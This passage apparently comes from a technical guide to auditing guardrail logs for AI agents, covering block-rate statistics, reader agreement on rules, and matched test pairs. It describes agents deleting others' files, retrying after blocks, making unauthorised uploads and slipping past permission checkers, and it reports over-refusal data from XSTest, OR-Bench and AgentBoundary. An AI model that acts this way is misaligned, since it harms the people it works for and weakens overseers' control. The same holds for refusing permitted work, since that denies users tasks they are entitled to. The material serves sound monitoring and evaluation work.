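Statisticians would describe this table with a model for the probability *p* that a given call triggers a given rule. The model works with the *log-odds*, which is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

log-odds of a trigger = baseline + rule effect + agent effect + task effect + rule-by-agent interaction

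Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so an effect of 0.69 doubles them and an effect of −0.69 halves them. When triggers are rare, as here, the odds are almost the same as the probability. The *interaction* is how much more or less often a particular agent triggers a particular rule than the separate effects would predict.

The table has no column for tasks, so this calculation leaves out the task effect for now. The baseline is the average of A and B on R1, which is 125 blocks in 33,300 calls, or a log-odds of −5.58. The effect of R2 is −1.97, because A and B trigger it about a seventh as often as R1. The effect of agent C is only 0.04, because C triggers R1 about as often as A and B do. Together, these predict about 18 blocks for C on R2. The log has 105, so the interaction between C and R2 has to be 1.75, which multiplies the odds by 5.8.

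The terms favour different verdicts, although none of them settles one:

| Term | When it is large | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Every agent triggers the rule often | A faulty rule, an ambiguous policy or detector error, but possibly a fault that all the agents share |
| Agent | One agent triggers every rule more often | Unwanted behaviour, or an agent with riskier work |
| Task | One kind of work brings blocks, whoever does it | A rule that doesn't fit that work, or instructions that leave too much open |
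| Rule-by-agent interaction | One agent often triggers one rule | A specific kind of unwanted behaviour, or a detector that misreads how this agent writes commands |

The last possibility is easy to overlook. If C often puts several commands on one line, a check that searches the whole line for `rm -rf` will block C more often than an agent that issues the same commands separately. The interaction would then come from detector error, even though it appears only with C.

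The model has nine free terms for nine counts, so it fits the table perfectly whatever the numbers are. It therefore only describes the log until the company adds information, such as further months or the task behind each call. Information about outcomes also helps, because a high rule effect doesn't make a rule bad. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) compares the rules that helped a commercial security centre detect incidents with those that mainly produced noise. Telling them apart required the centre's incident reports as well as its alerts.

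### Correcting for exposure and retries

The sixfold figure is a fair comparison only if the agents had equal opportunity to break R2. Each made about 33,300 calls, but only a deletion can break R2. Suppose the session records show that A attempted 900 deletions, B 1,000 and C 1,200. The fair comparison is blocks per attempted deletion, and C's rate is then about 4.8 times that of the others.

Retries also inflate the count, so the company can count all blocks in one session for the same rule and target as one incident, even if the agent worded the command differently each time. Suppose this reduces C's 105 blocks to 60 incidents and the 35 blocks of A and B to 30. The company also has to subtract the repeats from the number of attempted deletions.

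| Measure for R2 | A and B together | C | C's rate compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks per call | 35 in 66,600 | 105 in 33,300 | 6.0 times |
| Blocks per attempted deletion | 35 in 1,900 | 105 in 1,200 | 4.8 times |
| Incidents per separate deletion | 30 in 1,895 | 60 in 1,155 | 3.3 times |

So nearly half of the original ratio came from how the company counted. The remaining ratio has a 95% interval of about 2 to 5, which is still too high to attribute to chance. But the interval is too narrow if most of C's incidents come from a few sessions, since one confusing instruction can cause twenty bad deletions. The company should check how many sessions the 60 incidents come from before relying on the interval.

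Repeat attempts are worth recording in a separate column. C made 45 over 60 incidents, while A and B made five over 30. Whatever caused the first attempts, C retries much more often after a block, and the operator will want to know why.

### When one agent gets different work

C may simply get the jobs that involve deleting other people's files. The company can check by splitting the incidents by kind of work. Here are two ways the same totals could split between clean-up jobs, such as removing old builds, and everything else:

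| Possible split | Kind of work | A and B: incidents per deletion | C: incidents per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work explains the gap | Clean-up | 17 in 300 (5.7%) | 58 in 1,000 (5.8%) |
| | Other | 13 in 1,595 (0.8%) | 2 in 155 (1.3%) |
| The agent explains the gap | Clean-up | 14 in 800 (1.8%) | 38 in 700 (5.4%) |
| | Other | 16 in 1,095 (1.5%) | 22 in 455 (4.8%) |

In the first split, C behaves almost the same as the other agents when it does the same work. It has more incidents because it does most of the clean-up, where R2 interferes with every agent's work. Retraining or restricting C wouldn't help, and if the company gave the clean-up jobs to A, A would have the bad record instead. In the second split, C's rate is about three times as high in both kinds of work, so the tasks it was assigned can't be the reason.

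The comparison needs some overlap, meaning that more than one agent has done the same type of task. If only C ever did clean-up, the company couldn't separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the task, however long the log. It could create overlap by assigning jobs at random for a few weeks. The operator could separate the effects more cleanly still by deliberately varying the conditions and running a regression on them. "Clean-up" is also a broad label, and C may get the harder jobs within it.

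### The substitution test

Accident investigators face a similar problem when they decide whether to blame the person involved, such as a pilot or nurse. *Consequences 2*, part of an online guide to fair treatment after accidents, describes a test proposed in 1995 by Neil Johnston, a human-factors specialist and training captain at the airline Aer Lingus. Those judging the case imagine replacing the person with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience, then ask whether the substitute would have acted differently in the same circumstances.

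Vietnam Airlines includes the test in its guidance and has peers answer the question. If the substitute could have made the same error, the person is probably blameless. If not, the airline looks for systemic causes, such as poor training, before considering negligence. The form used at EPUT, a mental health trust in England's National Health Service, also covers whether the person missed training that colleagues received and whether senior staff failed to supervise.

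Before this question, the psychologist James Reason, who wrote much of the standard work on human error, asked whether the person knowingly did something that a colleague would have recognised as risky. This is his *foresight test*. For an agent, the equivalent question is whether it knowingly broke a rule, and we can't tell that from alert counts.

The company can carry out the substitution test with agents, whereas with people it has to be a thought experiment. It can give A and B the job on which C tried to delete the folder, with the same instructions and files, and see whether they try to delete it too. If they don't, the fault is probably specific to C. If they do, replacing C with either of them won't help, and the company should look at the instructions, the rule and the state of the machine.

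An airline uses this test to decide whether to blame someone, but the company uses it to decide what to repair. Even if the answer is "yes" and every agent would have made the same deletion, destroying a colleague's only copy of some test results is still unwanted. The test also requires a competent substitute. A human engineer is useful as a substitute because people don't share the agents' training, but people make mistakes too, like the testers who approved most of Anthropic's planted commands.

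### Sorting 14 million refusals on Android phones

Security researchers have tried to automate this kind of comparison on a very large log. Android phones enforce a policy called SEAndroid, which lists what each kind of program may do with each kind of file or device. The phone refuses anything the list doesn't allow and logs the refusal. Some refusals stop attacks, while others occur because the policy lacks a permission that a legitimate program needs, which is the equivalent of a faulty guardrail rule.

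*EASEAndroid* (Wang, Enck and colleagues, 2015) describes a system for telling whether a refusal points to a bad rule or a misbehaving program, tested on 1.3 million logs that Samsung devices produced during 2014. Wang's dissertation, *Automatic Generation, Refinement and Analysis of Security Policies* (2016), gives the details. The logs contained more than 14 million refusals. Removing duplicates left about 145,000, and generalising the details, for instance by ignoring the number Android assigns to each running app, reduced these to 3,530 patterns. Each pattern identifies the program, the object it tried to use, the permission it requested, and the policy's labels for the program and the object.

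The system started with the existing policy and 17 malicious patterns from nine known attack tools. It then judged unknown patterns in three ways:

- *By who else does it.* If most of the programs that attempt an action are known to be malicious, the action probably is too. It also judges an unknown program by the actions it attempts.
- *By closeness to a rule.* A program that may write to a file but may not append to it has probably run into a gap in the policy. A pattern close to one of the policy's explicit prohibitions is probably malicious.
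- *By what happens around the same time.* Attacks often take several steps, so a pattern that keeps appearing within ten minutes of known malicious ones is suspect.

Each newly labelled pattern became evidence for judging the next ones. How well this worked depended on how much agreement the researchers required before the system applied a label:

| Agreement required | Patterns labelled | "Malicious" labels that were correct | "Benign" labels that were correct |
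|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 91% | 63% | 59% |
| Main setting | 74% | 97% | 91% |
| Most | 62% | 97% | 100% |

At the main setting, the system correctly labelled 336 patterns as benign and 2,182 as malicious, mislabelled 106, and left 906 unlabelled. Most of the unlabelled patterns were rare, and Wang thought some were probably isolated attacks. An operator can expect a similar set of unlabelled patterns that someone has to read.

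The researchers judged the labels' accuracy by comparing them with a later policy that human analysts had written and by consulting experienced analysts. The later policy permitted everything the system had proposed to allow, but it contained only 52 of the 280 new prohibitions the system had proposed. Wang wrote that many of the others needed deeper investigation. The accuracy score for benign labels therefore has firmer support than the score for malicious ones.

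Mistakes also spread when the system reuses its own labels. After the first two months of logs, it had wrongly labelled four patterns as malicious. It used those four to judge others, and by December it had wrongly labelled 72. An operator who lets a model sort guardrail alerts and feeds its verdicts back in as examples runs the same risk, so a person should check a sample of the verdicts before each new round.

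One of the benign cases resembles the invented company's R1. Several of Android's own system programs kept failing to read the phone's time-zone files. The programs had different jobs but needed the same few files, and the policy had never given those files a separate label. In another case, two methods marked a pattern as malicious, while the comparison with existing rules marked it as benign because a rule almost allowed it. The program turned out to have the wrong label. Untrusted apps were moving themselves into more privileged categories, a kind of attack the researchers had not seen on Android before. A suspicious action that looks permitted can therefore mean that the agent has acquired a role it should not have.

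Most of the patterns that the system labelled correctly were malicious, whereas Al-Mamory and Zhang found that the causes of their alarms were mostly harmless. The logs differ in that Samsung's policy already allowed the normal operations of apps, so ordinary activity rarely reached its log. Likewise, a guardrail whose rules have been used and corrected for a year may produce a larger share of real alerts than one that went live last week.

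### Agreement among agents that share a fault

Even when alerts are spread evenly across many programs, the programs can still be at fault rather than the policy. In the Android data, Wang found 62 different programs trying to read and write the phone's graphics device directly, and they were exploiting a known vulnerability. Wang notes that attack tools and repackaged apps often share the same malicious actions.

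AI agents can share faults for a similar reason. If A, B and C all run on the same model with different instructions, their agreement on R1 is closer to one observation than to three. A model that learned in training to finish tasks by almost any means may upload files to outside hosts when running as any of the three agents, and their alert counts will then be similar. Agreement among agents from different developers is better evidence, but their models may have learned the same habits from similar text and training tasks.

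This affects the substitution test as well. If the company replaces C with another agent built on the same model and gets the same deletion, it learns little about whether the rule is at fault. It would learn more from using another developer's agent, or an engineer who does the job without knowing what C did. For R1, the company should find out what the 290 uploads to the test-report host contained and who set them up. If the company's own script sends only test results there, the agents' shared training doesn't matter for those blocks. The other 90 R1 blocks have no such explanation yet, and similar counts across agents are no reason to excuse them.

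## Asking independent readers what the rule says and what it should say

The company still doesn't know why all three agents keep triggering R3, the rule against changes to access settings. Someone has to read the entries, but a single reader may find what they already suspect. A reader who knows that the guardrail blocked a command is likely to look for something wrong with it, and one who knows that agent C issued it may remember C's deletions. The company can get a fairer answer from several people who read the same cases separately, without knowing either fact.

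### Two questions about each block

For each rule, the company draws a random sample of blocks, say 40. It mixes in a similar number of related calls that the guardrail allowed, because readers who see only blocks already know the guardrail's verdict. It removes the agent's name, the refusal message and everything that happened afterwards. It keeps the user's request, what the agent had read, the exact command, the state of whatever the command would have affected, and the text of the rule in force that day.

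Each reader then answers two questions without discussing them with the others:

1. Does the rule's text forbid this action?
2. Should this action be forbidden?

Readers should answer the first question for every case before they start the second. Otherwise, someone who thinks an upload is harmless may start reading permission for it into the rule. The second question is about what the operator wants, so at least one reader should be able to speak for the operator. Readers should answer it only for the action in front of them. When the company chooses a repair, it can decide whether a deliberately broad rule is worth keeping.

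| Does the text forbid it? | Should it be forbidden? | Verdict on the block |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Detector error |
| Yes | No | Faulty rule |
| Yes | Yes | Unwanted behaviour |
| No | Yes | Unwanted behaviour that the guardrail stopped by luck; the rule has a gap |
| Readers disagree | Any answer | Ambiguous policy, once the company has ruled out missing context and careless reading |

If readers agree on what the rule says but not on what it should forbid, the operator has to decide what to forbid before anyone can call the agent's behaviour unwanted. If readers say that one of the allowed calls in the sample should have been forbidden, the guardrail missed it.

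### Cohen's kappa on R3

Suppose two readers answer the first question for 40 R3 blocks, with the allowed calls left out of the count:

| | Second reader: forbidden | Second reader: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: forbidden | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| First reader: allowed | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 21 | 19 | 40 |

The two readers agree on 24 of the 40 blocks, or 60%, but they would agree on about half by guessing. If each answered at random, saying "forbidden" as often as in the table, both would say "forbidden" in 0.575 × 0.525 = 30% of cases and both would say "allowed" in 0.425 × 0.475 = 20%.

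*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.600 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.19

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these readers are about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With only 40 cases, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. The company can't say precisely how unclear R3 is, but it can rule out anything close to perfect agreement.

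The two kinds of disagreement in the table are almost equally common, 9 against 7. If the readers differed only in strictness, nearly all the disagreements would go in the same direction. A difference in strictness may explain a result in *DRIP-R* (2026), a test of agents working under ambiguous retail policies. For one pair of model judges, the scores for following the policy had a rank correlation of 0.51 but a kappa of only 0.08. Rank correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness, whereas kappa counts it as disagreement.

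Suppose the results for R1, the rule against uploads to outside hosts, are very different. Both readers say the text forbids the upload in 36 of 40 blocks, and they disagree on the other four. When asked what the rule should say, they agree that 31 of the 40 uploads should be allowed and six forbidden, and they disagree on three. Most of the 31 are test reports going to the host that the company's own script uses. The text is clear but wrong for most of these blocks, so R1 is faulty.

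Kappa would have hidden this. On the first question the R1 readers agree 90% of the time, but both say "forbidden" so often that chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. Adding 40 allowed calls that both readers correctly identify as permitted would raise it to 0.90 without changing their answers on the blocks. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) reports the same problem with four models that sorted regulatory requirements into those that code can check and those that need judgment. Their kappas were 0.20 to 0.50, but four of the six pairs of models reached at least 78% of the highest kappa possible given how often each model chose each category. An operator should therefore look at the full table of answers and compare kappas only between samples with a similar mix of cases.

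### Unclear text, missing context or a careless reader

Kappa can be low even when R3 is well written, because the case file may leave out a fact the readers need. Suppose an agent gives an account called "build-7" permission to write to a folder. If the case file doesn't say whether the account already had that permission, the readers have to guess whether the command changes anything.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, distinguish readers who can't decide from readers who reach different decisions. They ask each reader whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. A reader who answers "yes" only to the first question scores 1, one who answers "yes" only to the second scores 0, and one who gives the same answer to both scores 0.5. If the average score is *x*, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*),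 which runs from 0 to 1.

The measure reaches its maximum both when ten readers split evenly between 1 and 0 and when all ten score 0.5. It can be divided into a part that comes from indecision within each reader and a part that comes from differences between readers. In the first case all of it comes from differences, and in the second all of it comes from indecision. Knowing which part is larger can help in choosing what to do next. Dong and colleagues cite Chen and Zhang (2023), who found that added context helps undecided readers, while discussion helps readers who hold different views. Giving everyone the same treatment tended to reduce one problem while worsening the other.

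For R3, the company can add the missing fact and ask again. If the readers now agree, the problem was in the case file. If they still disagree, each can point to the words in the rule that decided their answer. Suppose 11 of the 16 disputed blocks stopped commands that make a script executable, and the agent had written the script itself. One reader counts a file's permissions as "access settings", while the other thinks the phrase means people's accounts. Both have the same facts and have read the rule carefully, so the problem is in the rule's wording.

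The company can identify careless readers by including a few cases with an obvious answer and repeating some later in a different order. A harder test for a model is to reword the policy without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that some models' verdicts flipped after such changes. Depending on the model, 18% to 43% of the flips were on clear cases where the policy's meaning had not changed. One verdict stayed the same through the original run and three repeats, then reversed when an exception unrelated to the case was moved to the front of the policy. An operator who took that flip as a sign of ambiguity would rewrite a rule that was already clear.

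### Finding and fixing unclear rules

Disputes like this are common with rules written for AI. He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They asked five other language models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the majority in more than half of the conversations.

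He and colleagues measure disagreement on a single case by the *entropy* of the readers' answers, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of readers who give each answer. With two possible answers, entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the readers split evenly. Among five readers, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. Unlike kappa, which needs a set of cases, entropy can be calculated for each case, so an operator can find the most disputed blocks and read those first.

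They tried two ways to reduce disagreement. The first was to tell every reader how to interpret the rule, for example narrowly or according to its purpose. On the five rules tested, readers without this instruction disagreed the most or nearly the most. The second was to rewrite the rule in rounds. In each round, a model proposed new wordings, and a judge model applied each one to disputed cases under twelve styles of interpretation. The wording that caused the least disagreement went into the next round.

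One rule originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version says that a reply must "not promote or condone" them, and average entropy on 5,000 conversations fell from 0.27 to 0.03. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture, and readers of the old rule had to decide whether a reply such as a cake recipe broke it by not opposing torture. The new rule makes these cases clear, but it is also weaker, since a reply that discusses torture neutrally now complies.

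Seven people checked the rewordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the selected versions. But He and colleagues warn that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. For example, readers would agree perfectly on how to apply a rule that forbade everything. If the company rewrites R3 to cover "account permissions, and permissions on files the agent did not create", it should ask its readers again what the rule says and what it should say.

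A log contains only situations that have already come up. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated new ones in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to test OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. Models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. In one of the resulting 410,000 scenarios, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

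Twelve models from four developers answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), and a model placed the actual answers on the scale. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the placements for whichever of the two values divided the models more. If half the answers were at 0 and half at 6, the score would be 3. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

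They then had three judge models check five OpenAI models' answers against the spec. All five models failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In some of these scenarios, the spec required the models both to assume good intentions and to withhold risky information.

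Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose which cases to read, but it doesn't prove a defect. At least one model passed in about 90% of even the most disputed scenarios. The evidence for defects also comes from models, and the three judges had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% would have been 49.4%. The method can also miss a problem when every model makes the same choice. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the spec they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

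*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses this idea to maintain a policy. When models from different vendors disagree about a conversation, a model traces the disagreement to a section of the policy and drafts a correction for a person to review.

Ambiguity can also make an agent look incompetent. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines a test in which agents handle airline bookings. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets every passenger change cabin. It doesn't specify whether a basic economy passenger may upgrade and then change the flight. Some agents allowed this and others refused, and the test marked one of these choices wrong.

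Cao calls a gap like this a loophole if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or silent, and a competent person could defend the same decision. Loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Three models succeeded in 37% of their runs on those tasks and 51% on the others. Some of that difference comes from selection, because Cao confirmed loopholes only in tasks where at least one run had failed. The test's maintainers later fixed the tasks one at a time without changing the clause that caused the problem, and they allowed the upgrade trick in one task but refused it in another. The company could make the same mistake if it settled each disputed R3 block separately without changing the wording.

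How much of the policy a reader sees can also change the answer. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 scenarios and a simplified version of OpenAI's spec with 57 rules. Each model applied every rule alone and again as part of the full set. The verdicts differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the models were nearly always more lenient with the full set. Given only the rule on regulated advice, one model decided that a reply about giving melatonin to a 10-year-old broke it, but the same model found no violations when given all the rules.

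The overall verdicts conflicted more often as the number of rules grew, from 10–30% of scenarios with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Some of this could be accumulated error. If a judge wrongly flagged each rule 1% of the time, independently of the others, it would raise at least one false flag in 44% of scenarios with 57 rules. That doesn't explain the leniency on individual rules. Liao and colleagues reduced the conflicts both by training a judge and by rewriting the rules to state which ones take priority, so neither the readers nor the text caused all of them. The company should give every reader R3 with the same surrounding policy, including any exceptions. Otherwise some of the disagreement will come from differences between the case files.

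### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The readers' verdicts are an imperfect standard for grading the guardrail, because readers can be wrong, or right without a valid explanation. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 analysts at a European security operations centre to judge six real cases from their own systems in 30 minutes and explain each decision. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60.

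The 83% is less impressive given that an analyst who always answered "false" would have scored 67%, since four of the six cases were false alarms. In one case, a firewall rule permitted some unusual connections by developers. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one explained why. More analysts could explain an alarm when a single fact settled the matter. Eight could explain the alarms from a scheduled security scan, because the centre's list of machines identified the scanner.

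The paper lists an alert about Windows connectivity checks as a false alarm in its answer key, but calls it a true alarm in a footnote because the machine should never have sent that traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls to 75%. The study covers only analysts at one centre, working under time pressure, and some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The result still matters, because an analyst who can't explain a false alarm can't say whether to repair the detector or the rule.

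Reader errors also distort the count of real alerts, especially when few are real. Suppose readers mislabel 17% of real alerts and 17% of false ones, and only 5% of alerts are real. They would label about 20% of all alerts as real, 4% correctly and 16% wrongly. The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct the count if the company knows its readers' error rates, which it can estimate by giving them some cases whose answers it has already established.

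For each answer, readers should quote the words in the rule and cite the fact in the record that decided it. If a reader can't, another reader should take the case. The case file should put the important facts where readers will find them. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of machines.

### When the readers are models

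If three people each made independent errors 17% of the time, their majority would be wrong in about 8% of cases. Language models could provide many more readers at little cost, but their errors may not be independent, because they can share blind spots with the agent, the guardrail's classifier and one another.

The evidence supports this objection. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families language-reasoning questions that 100 people had already answered. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

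effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges of which of two replies was better. They were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable.

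Rhodes's results are the most relevant to guardrail rules. When all four models agreed that code could check a requirement, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% of the time on the rules of a working AI agent. The agent's rules sounded mechanical, and all four models wrongly judged that code could check some of them. The exact figures are less certain because a language model supplied most of the reference answers for the agent's rules.

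A more varied panel does help. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open-weight models to six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The added models made more varied mistakes but were also wrong more often, and accuracy rose only from 90% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies reached 93% by themselves.

It's reasonable to guess that adding people would help, but Hossain and colleagues mixed models only with other models. Models can't yet replace human readers. When Dong and colleagues had a model play 30 different readers and rank 20 university speech policies by ambiguity, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with real people's ranking.

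The company could have models judge each case, excluding those that run its agents and its guardrail, and have people decide every case on which the models disagree. The models could all make the same mistake, so people would also judge a random sample of the unanimous cases without seeing the models' verdicts. If they read 60 of those and found no errors, up to about 5% of the unanimous verdicts could still be wrong.

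## Testing the guardrail with matched allowed and forbidden cases

Once readers agree on what should happen in a set of cases, the company can use those cases to test the guardrail. The monthly block rate can't replace this test, because a strict guardrail and badly behaved agents can produce the same rate.

Suppose the three agents attempted 1,000 uploads during the month and the guardrail blocked 380 of them under R1. If it caught 95% of the uploads the company wants to stop and blocked 5% of the others, about 37% of the uploads were unwanted, and the agents need urgent attention. If it caught 95% of the unwanted uploads but also blocked 35% of the acceptable ones, only 5% of the uploads were unwanted, and most of the blocks were mistakes.

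Matched cases remove this uncertainty because the tester decides how many actions are forbidden. Each pair contains one action the guardrail should allow and one it should block, and the two differ only in the feature the rule targets.

### One pair for R1

For R1, the rule against uploads to outside hosts, the allowed and forbidden cases differ only in the destination. In both, a user asks the agent to back up the day's results, and the agent uploads the same file with the same program. The file goes to a storage account that the company rents in the allowed case, and to a stranger's account with the same provider in the forbidden case.

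| Company's storage | Stranger's storage | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Blocked | The guardrail responds to the destination |
| Blocked | Blocked | It reacts to something both halves share, such as the upload command |
| Allowed | Allowed | It misses the violation, or never checks this kind of call |
| Blocked | Allowed | It may be relying on a misleading detail, such as the account's name |

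A guardrail that blocks everything or allows everything gets half the cases right, so the company should count a pair as passed only if both verdicts are correct. Such a guardrail then scores zero, and one that guesses at random passes a quarter of the pairs.

Both accounts should have neutral names, so that the guardrail can pass only by checking who owns each one. If the stranger's account were called "free-file-drop", the guardrail could pass by reading the name. The text gives no such clue in 140 of the 142 tasks in *DeputyBench* (2026), a test of whether business agents respect permissions. In those tasks, the starting text is identical whether or not the agent has authorisation, and only the state of the company's systems differs. A check that reads only this text and always gives the same answer to the same input can therefore pass at most 1.4% of the pairs of authorised and unauthorised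 cases.

If the guardrail gives both cases in a pair the same verdict, the company should first compare the inputs the guardrail received. If they are identical, the guardrail lacks the fact that distinguishes the cases, and retraining won't supply it. Anthropic fixed a problem of this kind in auto mode, where the same push of code to a repository can be routine or a leak depending on the destination. Before an agent pushes code, the classifier now receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

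One pair proves little, so the company should write perhaps 30, with different files, wordings and upload programs. Even if the guardrail passed all 30, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The company should also run each pair several times, because results can vary between runs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the same 24 unauthorised actions through Claude Code's checker three times in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, and the checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

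### Why the allowed half matters

A broken guardrail can get a perfect score on a test that contains only forbidden actions. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed each of fifty operations, such as paying a refund, in two lawful and two forbidden situations. For example, an employee's authority to approve refunds might be active in one situation and revoked in another.

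In one comparison, the same small model reviewed 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests in each of two output formats. No forbidden request got through with either format, but 71 lawful requests got through with the first and only ten with the second. With the second format, the model often failed to return a verdict the program could read, so the program blocked the request. These failures caused 58 of the 80 blocks on forbidden requests.

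A similar failure made a commercial product, Claude Code, look safer than it was. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced its checker's default model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the checker missed only one of the 24 unauthorised actions, down from ten. But Opus 5.5 had refused to review any of the 197 requests that reached the second pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

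Tests of agents need allowed cases too, because an agent that doesn't carry out a harmful request may be unable to. *Lumen-bench* (2026) pairs 11 harmful requests with 11 benign ones that use the same kinds of tool operation. Models took the harmful action in 271 (about 10%) of the 2,733 trials where they had completed the benign request.

### From XSTest to agents with tools

Researchers first built tests like this for chatbots, which often refused harmless questions because of a single word. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions of ten types, including questions with double meanings, figures of speech and video game violence. They then edited as few words as possible to make 200 unsafe counterparts, for example changing killing "a Python process" to killing "a person". Three of the researchers marked the chatbots' answers by hand.

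| Model | Safe questions refused, fully or partly | Unsafe questions refused, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original safety instructions | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 2 without them | 30% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 19% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 99.5% |

Mistral 7B without safety instructions would be the best model in the table if it were judged only on safe questions, but it also answered most of the unsafe ones. Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put violent words in a safe setting, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to *lexical overfitting*, meaning that a model reacts to particular words instead of the whole sentence. A script that blocks any command line containing `rm -rf` has the same weakness.

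XSTest soon became too easy. Llama 3, for example, answered nearly all its safe questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore automated the writing of test prompts. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each one into five that sounded harmful but were safe. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, including a selected set of about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. *OR-Bench* also includes 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

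Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Refusals of the hard safe prompts fell from 57% to 13% over successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard safe prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% and GPT-4o 7%.

Those percentages don't show how often the models refuse safe requests in ordinary use, because the hard set consists of prompts that models had already refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct. In a check against human labels, the three-model vote labeled 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Any harmful prompts that remain are probably concentrated in the hard set, since models refuse harmful prompts more often. A company that generates test cases with a model should have people check the allowed cases.

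Single questions don't test an agent well, because the facts that decide whether an action is permitted may appear only partway through a task. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, wrote four versions of each task with the same tools and similar steps. One is ordinary permitted work and another is openly harmful. The other two test whether appearances mislead the agent: an authorised task that looks risky, and an unauthorised one that looks routine. They ran 17 combinations of model and agent program on 1,000 such sets. These are some of the results:

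| Model | Authorised but risky-looking tasks completed | Unauthorised but routine-looking tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 90% | 66% |

The two Qwen rows suggest that the tasks were not too difficult, because the uncensored version completed 90% of them. Over-refusal probably explains most of the ordinary version's failures.

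The program around the model also affects the results. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the authorised tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 37% in OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep acting until it finishes. The model was about equally safe in both. The company should therefore test its agents in the program they will run in.

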